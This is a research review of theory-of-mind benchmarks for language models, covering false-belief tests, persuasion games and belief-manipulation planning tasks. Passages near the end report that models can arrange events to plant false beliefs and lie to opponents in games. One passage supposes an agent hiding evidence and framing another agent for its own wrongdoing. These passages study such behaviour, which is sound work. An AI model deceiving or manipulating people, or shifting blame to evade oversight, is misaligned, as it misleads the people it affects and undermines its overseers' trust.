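A builder who wants a model to play Joan can look up its scores on theory-of-mind tests. In most of these tests, the model reads a short story and answers questions about what the characters know, think or want. According to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers 58 papers, most research on machine theory of mind uses false-belief stories like the one about Sally and Anne. Models have improved so much that many of the older questions no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, and newer tests are designed to rule out correct answers reached without tracking anyone's beliefs.

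### How a test is built and scored

Suppose Joan puts a spare key in a drawer and leaves. While she is out, her assistant moves the key to a tin. A tester would ask the model where the key is now, where it was at the start, and where Joan will look for it when she returns. The first two questions are controls, which check that the model has followed the story. The third is the belief question.

The tester also writes a true-belief twin, in which Joan stays in the shop and watches her assistant move the key, so she will look in the tin. Each row of the table shows a rule that a model could follow and the answers that rule would produce.

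| Rule | Where is it now? | Where was it at first? | Where will Joan look? | Where will she look in the twin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track what Joan saw | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Always name the key's present place | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Always name its first place | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Assume that the character is always mistaken | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |

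A model that has read many Sally-Anne stories could learn to assume that the character is always mistaken. It would then answer every question about the false-belief story correctly, and only a matching true-belief story would reveal the assumption. True-belief stories also help to explain failures, which is why *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends them as a baseline. A model that fails both versions may not have understood the text, while one that fails only the false-belief version probably has trouble with beliefs.

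Testers can score each answer separately or give credit only when the model answers every question about a story correctly. In *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) attribute the stricter rule to ToMi, a 2019 collection of computer-generated stories about objects moved between containers. Under this rule, a model that gets 90% of individual questions right would get credit for a set of 16 questions only 19% of the time, if its mistakes are independent.

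### The dispute over early results

Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave 40 false-belief tasks to a series of models. The first version of GPT-3 (2020) solved about 40% of them, and a version from January 2022 solved 70%, which Kosinski compared to the performance of six-year-olds. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, list several similar claims from the time, including one that GPT-4 had "a very advanced theory of mind".

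*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) changed small details in two of the tasks that GPT-3.5 had passed. In the original version of one task, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. Asked to complete the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of", GPT-3.5 correctly gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%.

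| Version of the story | Probability of "chocolate" | Is "chocolate" right? |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque bag, Sam reads the label | 99% | Yes |
| The bag is transparent | 95% | No |
| The bag is opaque, but Sam can't read | 98% | No |
| A friend has told Sam that it holds popcorn, and she believes the friend | 97% | No |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | No |

In the other task, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is away, and both men later return. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark then thinks the cat is in the basket, although he put it in the box himself. A model would give this answer if it assumed that people in such stories are always mistaken.

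Ullman argued that a few failures like these should outweigh many passes. If a machine gets 100 simple multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261, it probably hasn't learned to multiply, even though its average is above 99%. This argument works for deciding whether a model has a general ability, but someone building agents only for ordinary conversations may reasonably care more about the average. The measurements were also fragile. When Ullman asked what Sam loves eating, GPT-3.5 correctly favoured popcorn in the transparent-bag story. An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite, apparently because the prompt contained an extra space.

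Kosinski's revised paper, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), used stricter scoring. Each task now had three true-belief controls, plus reversed versions of all four stories, and a model had to solve all eight stories to get credit. GPT-3's November 2022 version, newer than the one that had scored 70%, solved only 20% of the tasks. GPT-4 solved 75%, which again matched six-year-olds. Since each task involved 16 prompts, GPT-4 must have answered nearly all of them correctly, and it can't have done so by assuming that everyone is mistaken.

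Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, tested models with a wider range of stress tests and concluded that the models relied partly on superficial cues. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to his questioners' body language.

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for the cause of the errors by changing the transparent-container story a little at a time. They found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, add that spelling out this step removed many of the errors, and suggest that the models had too little knowledge of transparent bags. The cause of these errors matters less for a simulation, because a model that can't work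 out what Joan learns by looking through her shop window will still get her beliefs wrong.

### Comparing models with people

Ullman assumed that his changes wouldn't matter to anyone with a theory of mind. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tested 757 people on similar alterations, and they failed half of them. The researchers couldn't tell whether people and models failed for the same reason, but a model's errors on these stories don't by themselves show that it reasons unlike a person.

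The main study compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B with about 50 people on each of five tests. Both the people and the models got nearly all the false-belief questions right. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony, understanding hints and explaining stories about things like misdirection. It did worse than people on faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without realising it. In one story, Lisa visits Jill's new house and calls the curtains horrible, and the model has to say whether Lisa knew that Jill had just bought them.

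GPT-4 usually replied that the story didn't give enough information. When Strachan and colleagues asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time. It could make the inference but had answered the original question too cautiously. LLaMA2-70B had outscored people on the original question, where the correct answer is always "no", but further tests suggested that it tended to say people were ignorant whether or not they were. The original scores therefore ranked the two models in the wrong order.

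### Making the answers harder to guess

A writer who creates a true-belief version of a false-belief story by hand may change more than the character's knowledge. BigToM, a 2023 test, avoids this by having a language model fill in causal templates, which specify what the character wants, what changes in the situation and whether the character perceives the change. The designers can then alter only what the character perceives. Chen and colleagues describe three kinds of question in BigToM: what someone believes given what they perceived, what they will do given what they perceived, and what they believe given what they did. A builder could compare the scores for each kind to see whether a model is better at predicting a character's actions or at inferring beliefs from them. BigToM covers only first-order beliefs.

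Stories also tend to state outright who was in the room. FANToM, also from 2023, uses conversations in which speakers leave and return, so the model must infer what each of them missed. The model then answers up to six types of question about the same information, such as what an absent speaker believes and which speakers know the answer. A model might correctly say that someone doesn't know about a new dog, then include that person in a list of everyone who does. FANToM calls this "illusory" theory of mind. Jung and colleagues took their conversations from this test.

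ExploreToM, which Melanie Sclar and colleagues released in 2024, generates new stories instead of relying on a fixed set. A program tries out sequences of events, such as people leaving a room, moving objects or talking in private, and searches for those that a model gets wrong. A language model then turns them into prose. Because the program looks for failures, a low score shows that failures are easy to find, but not how often they would occur in ordinary stories. Ullman had warned that developers can also use generators to produce training data. A model could then learn to handle every kind of story the program produces without anyone finding out what it had learned.

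### Nested beliefs and earlier beliefs

HI-TOM, another 2023 test, has five questions for each story, ranging from where an object really is to a fourth-order belief, such as where Anne thinks Bob thinks Carol thinks Dave thinks it is. A model could answer some of these questions by tracking who was present, without representing any nested beliefs. If people only leave the room and never talk about the object afterwards, the answer is wherever the object was when everyone named in the question was last together. Characters in HI-TOM can also communicate, which can make this shortcut fail.

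A long simulation needs a record of what people used to believe, which most tests leave out. If Pete convinces Joan that her customers walk, she should still remember that she used to think they drove. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) tests this with 5,794 multiple-choice questions about conversations in which someone changes their mind. In one conversation, Alex thinks a restaurant takes same-day bookings, then learns that it needs 24 hours' notice. The table shows the average accuracy of six models; guessing would score 25%.

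| Question | Correct |
|---|---|
| When did the person's belief change? | 67.5% |
| What does the person believe after the change? | 63.9% |
| What does one person think the other believes? | 47.2% |
| What does someone falsely assume about the other? | 44.7% |
| What did the person believe before the change? | 27.7% |

Llama 3.1 8B scored only 12% on questions about earlier beliefs. This is well below chance, so it must have chosen particular wrong answers too often, probably the person's new belief. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 41%. All six models are fairly old or small, and a language model wrote the conversations. Nguyen and colleagues did not test human participants, so it is unclear how well people would do. A builder who stores Joan's beliefs outside the language model can avoid part of the problem with earlier beliefs by keeping the old entries with their dates.

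### Which tests are near their ceiling

Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *CogToM*, adapted or wrote 46 kinds of task, most of them based on psychological research, and gave the resulting 8,513 items to 22 models. They asked each model every question five times with the options in different positions, because models sometimes favour a particular letter. Llama 2 models averaged 45% to 55%, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max averaged over 80%.

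Average accuracy per question clustered around 90% to 100% on the kinds of task that earlier benchmarks had covered, even with the older models included. These tests are therefore of little help in choosing among the best models. Models also did well on most questions about emotions, desires and non-literal language. They did worse on the tasks that were new to such benchmarks, where many questions had an average accuracy below 60%.

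Models did worst at working out what someone else perceives. Their median score on these tasks was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, although the human experts agreed on every answer. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on recognising hidden emotions but only 62% on the see-know task, which tests whether a model can tell if someone knows about something based on whether they have seen it. A builder who relies on the model to decide what Joan could know needs the model to have this ability.

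Some features of CogToM may have affected these scores. The models had to reply with only the letter of an answer, which may have lowered the scores of those that do better when they write out their reasoning. Tong and colleagues built one spatial task from only five examples by swapping the nouns, so a model that misunderstood one example would repeat the error many times. GPT-5.1 wrote most of the items. Experts checked them and revised or discarded those on which people disagreed with its answers, but the items may still suit GPT-5.1 better than other models. Models released after GPT-5.1 (November 2025) may well do better on the difficult tasks.

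### Asking for the beliefs themselves

A model can answer a question correctly and still be wrong about what the characters believe. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice puts a ball in a box and, after Bob leaves, moves it to a basket. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box, but wrongly infer that Bob believes Alice thinks the ball is in the basket. Bob didn't see her move it, so he should assume she still thinks it is in the box. Asking where Bob will look can't reveal this mistake.

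In OmniToM, the model reads a story and lists the relevant facts and beliefs, including beliefs about other people's beliefs. A judge compares this list with a reference list. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's entries that match the reference) and recall (the share of reference entries that the model found). If the reference has 20 entries and the model writes 25, of which 15 match, its precision is 0.60, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is 0.67.

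The test has 895 stories. This table compares four of the models' F1 scores, multiplied by 100, with their accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions about the same stories.

| Model | Writing out beliefs | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.6 | 80.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.0 | 54.0% |
| Mistral Large | 53.5 | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 71.3% |

Gemma was second best of nine models at writing out beliefs but worst at answering questions, so the two formats measure partly different skills. The models listed a story's facts more reliably than individual characters' beliefs. In a separate labeling task, they often got wrong whether a belief's content was private, shared or public.

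The absolute scores are less informative than the rankings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, but it scored an F1 of only 72.9 against human-written references for 21 stories. When Bawatneh and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, every score rose by 14 to 19 points, but the order of the models barely changed.

### How much language statistics explain

Language models learn from patterns in text, so their scores can help to show how much of human performance such patterns could explain. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open-weight models on 192 versions of a story in which someone moves an object. The owner either sees the move or is away. For each version, the researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two locations:

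log odds = log P(original location) − log P(new location)

A model that accounts for what the owner saw should have higher log odds when the owner was away. Only 14 of the 41 models showed a reliable difference. The best model answered 74.5% correctly, and the average was 56.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The 613 human participants were right 82.7% of the time. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size.

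The researchers then used each model's log odds to predict people's answers. Adding whether the owner had seen the move improved the predictions substantially for all 41 models, which would not have happened if language patterns fully accounted for people's answers. These models were also trained on far more text than any person reads, so people probably rely on something else as well. However, the study excluded the leading proprietary models, and its main test had models complete a sentence without reasoning first. The results show what these models learned from text and don't set a limit on what a model could learn.

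People's answers did match the models' in one way. Both were more likely to choose the object's original location after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". Writers often use "thinks" when a belief is doubtful or false, so the word is a hint that John is wrong. Testers who always ask what a character thinks may therefore make false-belief questions easier and true-belief questions harder.

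### Games instead of stories

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used repeated games instead of stories in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*. Mentalization means inferring what others believe and intend, and using this to guide one's choices. In one game, the player was an employee who decided in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer decided whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to the player's expectations, so a player could do well by thinking about how their choices would affect it.

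Some models also played a version in which they were told to predict the employer's choice before making their own. The table shows the average payoff on a scale from 0 to 1 and how often players changed their choice from one round to the next.

| Player | Payoff | Changed choice |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.545 | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 0.533 | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.371 | 4% |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | 0.556 | 70% |
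| DeepSeek | 0.359 | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | 0.502 | 39% |

The payoffs of GPT-5 and of GPT-4.1 with the instruction didn't differ significantly from people's. But higher payoffs don't prove that a model understood its opponent. Gemini 2.0 Flash earned over 50% more with the instruction than without it, although it predicted the employer's choices less accurately than chance. It may have earned more simply because it became less predictable.

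The second game was rock-paper-scissors against three programs that reasoned to different depths. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three, and it did better as the programs became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. A simulation of Joan would be inaccurate if it outwitted her neighbours more often than she would. Copies of the same model also behaved much more alike than different people did, which is another case of flattening.

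### Contamination, shortcuts and validity

Contamination means that a model has seen the test, or something very like it, during training. Keller and Eisenmann describe this as a common criticism of Strachan and colleagues' results on published tests. But Strachan and colleagues also wrote new items with the same logic and different content. GPT-4 did about as well on these, so it probably hadn't just memorised the answers. It could still have learned the general pattern of such stories, which new names and objects don't change. Outsiders can't check this for most proprietary models, because the companies don't publish their training data.

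Good twins and varied questions make shortcuts less useful, but they can't establish construct validity, which here means that a test measures the same thing in a model as in a child. Bloom and German's objection that the Sally-Anne task requires much more than theory of mind applies to children too. Models raise a further difficulty because, unlike children, they may have read thousands of similar stories.

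Kosinski argued that researchers must either accept that models which pass theory-of-mind tests have theory of mind or question the use of those tests on people. Ullman replied that researchers can trust a test for children and still doubt a machine that passes it, because people judge minds partly by what they know of how those minds work. For example, it is rude to ignore a person who wishes you a nice day, but not to ignore a recording that says the same words. Ullman's reply is reasonable, but it means that no score alone could persuade a sceptic that a model has theory of mind.

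CogToM includes six tasks in roughly the order in which children master them, from different tastes to hidden emotions. In that order, Qwen-7B-Chat scored 5%, 28%, 52%, 40%, 68% and 71%. Builders therefore can't assume that a model that does well on hidden emotions will also do well on different tastes, as they could with a child. This makes it misleading to say that a model has the theory of mind of a six-year-old.

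Evidence from models' internal workings also suggests that the test may measure something different in models than in people. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found that Qwen2.5-14B uses some of the same components to reason about false beliefs and about outdated photographs, which involve no mind. People can have one ability without the other, as the results with older autistic children show.

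### Choosing a model for a simulation

A low score can rule a model out if the model failed the belief questions even when it understood the story and had room to reason. Most good models score high on older false-belief tests, so a high score there does little to help a builder choose between them. Scores on particular kinds of question are more useful. If the model must decide what Joan could know, scores on questions about seeing and knowing are relevant. They matter less if the harness already filters what she perceives, and questions about earlier beliefs or about what one character thinks of another may then matter more.

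Even a perfect score shows only that a model can answer direct questions about beliefs. SimpleToM showed that a model can correctly answer that Mary is unaware of the mould and still predict that she will report it. The highest score also isn't necessarily the most realistic, since about 17% of the answers in Trott and colleagues' human sample were wrong.

A builder can learn more from a small test based on the simulation itself. In one scene, Joan could hear the survey results at a public meeting, and in its twin, she could leave just before the official reads them out. The builder would ask several questions about each version, some without the word "thinks", and give credit for a pair only if the model answers both versions correctly. With only one question per version, a model that guesses between two answers would pass a pair a quarter of the time. The builder would also vary the prompt's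 layout, since Zhang found that this alone could make a character reveal things it hadn't heard. Leaving the scenes unpublished would keep them out of the next model's training data.

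## Tests in which the model must act on another's beliefs

Suppose that every time Pete talks to Joan, he mentions the children who walk to school. An agent playing Joan may correctly predict that he will mention them again, and still give him the same answer about parking. A question-and-answer test would give the agent credit for the prediction but would not detect that the prediction made no difference to the conversation.

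Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, call the ability to predict a partner literal theory of mind and the ability to adapt to that partner functional theory of mind. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the difference the knowing-doing gap. Testers can usually assume that a person who makes a prediction will also use it. Riemer and colleagues argue that testers can't assume this of a language model, so tests that measure only prediction are misleading.

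### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Their main evidence comes from rock-paper-scissors. A model played 100 rounds against a program that always made the same move, such as rock. A win was worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The researchers measured functional theory of mind by regret, the average number of points per round that the model lost by not playing the best reply:

regret = (1/T) Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

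Here T is the number of rounds, rₜ is what the model earned in round t, and r*ₜ is what the best reply would have earned. A player who chooses at random has a regret of about 1. The researchers also asked the model to predict its partner's moves, and calculated what its regret would have been if it had always played the best reply to its own predictions.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it had used its predictions | Actual regret |
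|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always played rock, Llama 2 almost always predicted the opponent's move correctly but did hardly better than a random player. Choosing the three moves equally often is the safest strategy against an opponent who might exploit any pattern, but when the opponent always plays rock, it gives up most of the wins available from always playing paper.

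This failure may have little to do with understanding other minds. When the researchers told Llama 3 70B what its partner's next move would be, its regret was still 0.24, about three times that of the simple learning program. The model had nothing left to infer about the partner, so its difficulty must have been in choosing a move. Riemer and colleagues think the models struggled to reason over a long record of rounds and payoffs. The DeepSeek model, which was trained to reason before answering, had very little regret even though its predictions were much worse. But its regret was 0.91, compared with 0.22 for the learning program, when the partner's moves depended on the model's.

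Low regret also doesn't require a theory of mind, since the learning program achieves it just by counting what happened before. Riemer and colleagues accept this, because they define the ability by what an agent achieves, not how. Their results still support the narrower claim that a builder can't tell from a model's predictions how the model will act. Someone building an agent to talk to Pete needs to know that, though someone who only wants to forecast his vote may not.

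### When one agent needs what another knows

Testers can rule out some other causes of failure by checking that agents can do a task when nothing is hidden from them. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 300 tasks in a simulated house. The agents have access to different rooms, hold private information and can send only a limited number of messages. An agent might know which object has to move but be unable to enter the room, so it has to work out whom to tell. The agents succeed if every object ends up in the required place or state. Afterwards, they answer questions about what the others know. The researchers discarded any task that agents failed even when given all the private information.

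On the harder half of the tasks, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 3% of its attempts but answered 44% of the questions about knowledge correctly. This gap between knowing and doing may be partly due to how the tasks were made, since the researchers generated them from examples mostly chosen because leading models had failed them. On the standard half, which used somewhat fewer such examples, GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both measures. Gemini Flash did better at acting than at answering, completing 42.5% of its attempts but answering only 27.5% of the questions correctly.

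Juneja and colleagues traced 93% of the failures they examined to problems such as withholding information, ignoring a partner's limits and sending messages to the wrong agent. These problems could come from failing to model what a partner knows or from poor planning, because an agent with few messages has to decide in advance how to use them. The check in which everything is revealed doesn't test this planning, since agents who already know everything don't need to decide whom to tell.

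### Finding out what someone wants and changing their choice

In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can find out what someone thinks and use it to persuade them, an ability they call planning theory of mind. In their game, MindGames, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals. The persuader knows how each proposal would affect three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust in it. The target knows only five of these nine effects. The persuader can reveal effects but can't lie.

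Telling the target everything doesn't work, because the researchers designed each game so that a fully informed target would prefer a different proposal. The table gives an example with illustrative scores. The persuader wants proposal A, and the target dislikes fast development, likes public trust and doesn't care about safety.

| What the target has learned | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Choice |
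|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet; it knows that C raises trust | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A slows development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C, its earlier choice |
| A slows development and C speeds it up | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Everything, including that B slows development and raises trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The target was a program that always chose the proposal with the highest score. It answered questions about its knowledge and preferences truthfully but gave no information unprompted. In one condition, the persuader could see the target's knowledge and preferences. In the other, the persuader had to ask about them before deciding what to reveal. The researchers tested 124 people and five models: o1-preview, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1.

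When the target's mind was hidden, people succeeded in 29% of games, 11 percentage points more than o1-preview. When it was visible, o1-preview succeeded in 78% and people in only 22%. The model was good at choosing which facts to reveal when it was given the target's preferences. It did badly in the hidden condition mainly because it didn't ask about those preferences. It revealed 2.3 facts on average in its first message, while people revealed 0.5. People asked for all the relevant information in about 40% of games, and no model did so in more than 23%.

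Further tests suggest that o1-preview could use the answers if something prompted it to ask. When it had to choose at each turn between revealing a fact and asking a question, it won 80% of the hidden games, in a sample of only 20. GPT-4o and the Llama models also asked more questions in such variants but won no more often, so their difficulty wasn't only a failure to ask. A persuader may have to track up to 17 pieces of information, and forgetting some would look the same as misunderstanding the target. The low human scores also suggest that the game is difficult for reasons other than theory of mind. Moore and colleagues suspect that many people didn't fully understand the instructions.

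### Persuading people without asking them anything

The same group later tested o3, a newer model than o1-preview, in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). They also replaced the program with human targets, some of whom played a role with assigned preferences while others acted on their own preferences. The table shows how often the persuader succeeded.

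| Target | Target's mind | Human persuaders | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 29% | 6% |
| Program | Visible | 22% | 65% |
| Person with assigned preferences | Hidden | 34% | 51% |
| Person with assigned preferences | Visible | 35% | 66% |
| Person with their own preferences | Hidden | 37% | 43% |
| Person with their own preferences | Visible | 54% | 94% |

When its target was the program, o3 did no better in the hidden condition than a persuader who revealed facts at random. With human targets, it did at least as well as human persuaders, and significantly better when it could see what the targets knew and wanted. It still rarely asked about the target's knowledge or preferences, doing so only 0.4 times per game in the hidden games with assigned preferences.

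Human targets probably made this easier. They could volunteer information, and they could choose the persuader's proposal when it was just as good for them as their original choice, whereas the program kept its original choice in a tie. The researchers calculated that o3's arguments and human persuaders' arguments in those hidden games would each have persuaded the program only 2% of the time, so both relied on their targets behaving more flexibly than the program. The games in which targets had their own preferences are weaker evidence, because only 41 of o3's games remained after exclusions.

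Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 associates certain cues with certain behaviour but lacks a causal model of how beliefs and desires produce it. They acknowledge that poor planning, limited working memory or difficulty with such an unhelpful target could also explain the results. The results with people give builders reason to be cautious about simulated persuasion. If the agent playing Pete wins Joan over, he may have done so by giving her a long list of facts, without considering why she objects. The result also depends on how Joan is simulated, since Pete will look more perceptive than he is if she volunteers her concerns.

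### Producing a belief by moving things

People can also influence beliefs without saying anything. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the Sally-Anne task by telling a model which beliefs to produce and letting it arrange the events, rather than asking it what Sally believes. Their test, NCP-ExploreToM (NCP stands for "non-conversational planning"), takes its rules for who sees what from ExploreToM, the generator of question-and-answer stories.

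One goal reads: Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room, Olivia is in the cafeteria, and the laptop is in the reception. A solution takes three steps:

1. Bring Olivia and the laptop into the break room, so that she sees it there.
2. Send Olivia to the cafeteria.
3. Move the laptop to the reception while she is away.

The characters go wherever the model sends them and believe only what they have seen. Some goals involve beliefs about other people's beliefs, and some combine up to three basic goals. The model succeeds only if every part of the goal is true at the end. The researchers placed each of 120 goals in five settings, such as a hospital and a hotel, for a total of 600 tasks. They tested six models and 40 people, with one person attempting each task. They also turned every task into a story with questions to compare acting with answering.

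| Player | Producing true beliefs | Producing false beliefs | Answering questions about false beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 80% | 77% |
| People | 89% | 55% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77% | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 34% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88% | 0.2% | 10% |

GPT-5 was the only model that did significantly better than people at producing false beliefs. It also did as well at acting as at answering questions, unlike the three models in the middle of the table. In 74 false-belief tasks, it produced the right beliefs but got at least one question wrong, and in 62 the reverse happened. A builder who relied on the questions alone would have ranked GPT-5 below all three of those models.

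Claude 3 Haiku's scores show why the false-belief tasks are more informative. A model may be able to produce a true belief just by putting everyone in the right room and letting them watch, but to produce a false one it must control what each person misses. False beliefs also often take more steps to produce, so a model can fail because it plans badly. Scores generally fell as the researchers combined more goals, which fits this explanation. A model may also produce one belief correctly and then undo it while working on another.

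The comparison with people has limits. The models received text, whereas people used a drag-and-drop display, which the researchers added after people did unexpectedly badly with a text version. The researchers also excluded people who couldn't complete two practice tasks. GPT-5's success rate varied more between settings than people's did, even though changing a hospital to a hotel doesn't change the logic. The model may have relied partly on familiar associations.

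### Teaching and manipulation

The ability to change beliefs by action can be used to teach or to manipulate. Joan's daughter could ask her to spend a Saturday at the till and watch customers arrive on foot. Someone who wanted to keep the street open could invite her to watch on a day of heavy rain, when many more people drive. Both plans depend on knowing what Joan will conclude from what she sees.

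Slater and colleagues give similar examples for AI agents. An assistant could show someone the latest flight data so that they realise a friend's plane will be late. An agent that had done something wrong could leave evidence that pointed to another agent and hide evidence that didn't. Every model was better at producing true beliefs than false ones, which the researchers consider a good sign for safety. This is weak reassurance about GPT-5, the most capable model they tested, because its difference was only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 for people. The researchers also told the models which beliefs to produce, so the test shows whether a model can deceive someone, not whether it would do so without being told to.

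### Choosing the same word

A Schelling point is a choice that two people who can't communicate can both make because each expects the other to find it obvious. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) uses Schelling points to test whether models can separate what they know from what both players know. In one game, a model playing a tailor and another playing a surgeon each pick a word from the same list (bicycle, scalpel, fabric and stitches), and they win if they pick the same one. The best choice depends on what they know about each other, which the researchers explain to both players.

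| What the players know | Intended word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both know each other's profession | Stitches | It fits both professions |
| Only the tailor knows the other's profession | Scalpel | The surgeon can only choose on the basis of their own profession, and the tailor can anticipate this |
| Neither knows the other's profession | Bicycle | It doesn't depend on either profession |

The researchers tested 14 models, each playing against a copy of itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the intended word in nearly every game in which at least one player knew the other's profession. Most of the others did so in only about 20% to 30% of games in which just one player knew. Usually the tailor picked fabric or stitches, as if the surgeon knew about the tailoring. When neither player knew, even Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly unless the prompt instructed it to consider the other player's knowledge. Models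 often picked the word for their own profession, another case of egocentric projection. Some described both players' knowledge correctly and still chose the wrong word.

A wrong word doesn't always show that a model has misunderstood its partner. In the last row of the table, a tailor who sees "scalpel" might guess that the partner is a surgeon. Two thoughtful players might then settle on "stitches", because it connects two of the other words. The researchers haven't tested people, so nobody knows whether human players would agree on "bicycle". Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the game's ten scenarios, which may have helped it find the intended words. And a copy of the same model is an unusually easy partner to match, since both players may share habits.

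### Knowing what one has missed

People need to keep track of what they themselves may have missed. If Joan read the council's plan in March and someone asks her about it in June, she should realise that the council may have changed it since. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested whether models can keep track of what they themselves may have missed as well as they keep track of what others have missed.

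The model plays in a team of two against two opponents. It reads about people entering and leaving a room and moving objects between containers, and learns which player must say what is in one of the containers. A correct answer earns that player's team one point. Before the question, the model can ask someone what is in a container, tell someone, or pass. Asking or telling loses half a point. If a teammate has missed a change, the model should tell them. If the teammate already has the right answer, it should pass. If the model has left the room while others are still inside, it should ask its teammate, because someone may have moved the object. Ackerman arranged the scenarios so that a model that always chose the same one of the two plausible actions would score 50%.

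Ackerman tested 28 models from seven providers, and ten people recruited from online groups about AI alignment. When models had to act without reasoning first, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance at any of the tasks. Several newer ones matched people at modelling others. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in 98% of scenarios about a teammate's knowledge, but in 50% of those about its own knowledge, where no model did much better. People did about equally well at both. When allowed to reason first, several recent models also matched people in scenarios about their own knowledge.

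Ackerman then tried to find out whether the models had lost track of who knew what or had simply chosen a poor strategy. In one version of the test, a list of what each player knew or believed replaced the story. The rules and points stayed the same. These are the average scores of seven of the more capable models without reasoning:

| What the model has to recognise | Story | List |
|---|---|---|
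| Whether it may have missed something | 53% | 92% |
| Whether its teammate has missed something | 89% | 98% |
| Whether its teammate's belief is true or false | 64% | 97% |
| Whether it is dealing with a teammate or an opponent | 61% | 77% |

These models could mostly choose the right action once they knew what everyone believed. Their main problem was working out those beliefs from the story quickly enough to act on them. The list helped six of the seven weakest models that Ackerman tried little or not at all, so those six must also have had trouble deciding what to do. A further experiment suggests that models had difficulty keeping track of beliefs. Without reasoning, they did worse when the story contained more changes in what people knew, but extra events that didn't affect anyone's knowledge made little difference.

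The scoring makes the result about self-knowledge harder to interpret. Asking guarantees a gain of half a point if the teammate answers truthfully. Passing earns a full point if the object is still where the model last saw it. A player who thinks this is more likely than not does better by passing, even if they know they may be wrong. But this probably doesn't explain most of the failures. The models usually asked when they had the list, even though the scoring was the same. When Ackerman asked six models directly whether they knew for certain what was in the container, they were right only 61.5% of the time, compared with 95% for the same question about a teammate.

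The models may have assumed that nothing happened unless the story mentioned it. That is reasonable for most stories, but under the rules of this game, players won't hear about changes they didn't see. In a simulation, the same assumption would make Joan too sure of things she learned months ago.

Models that reasoned first were also better at deceiving opponents, which the rules allowed. They were more likely to lie when an opponent had the right answer and to pass when the opponent was wrong. The newest Claude, GPT and Gemini models in the study told fewer lies than their predecessors. Ackerman suggests that this may be because of how the models were trained to behave. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are among the newest models tested in these studies, and both already have successors.

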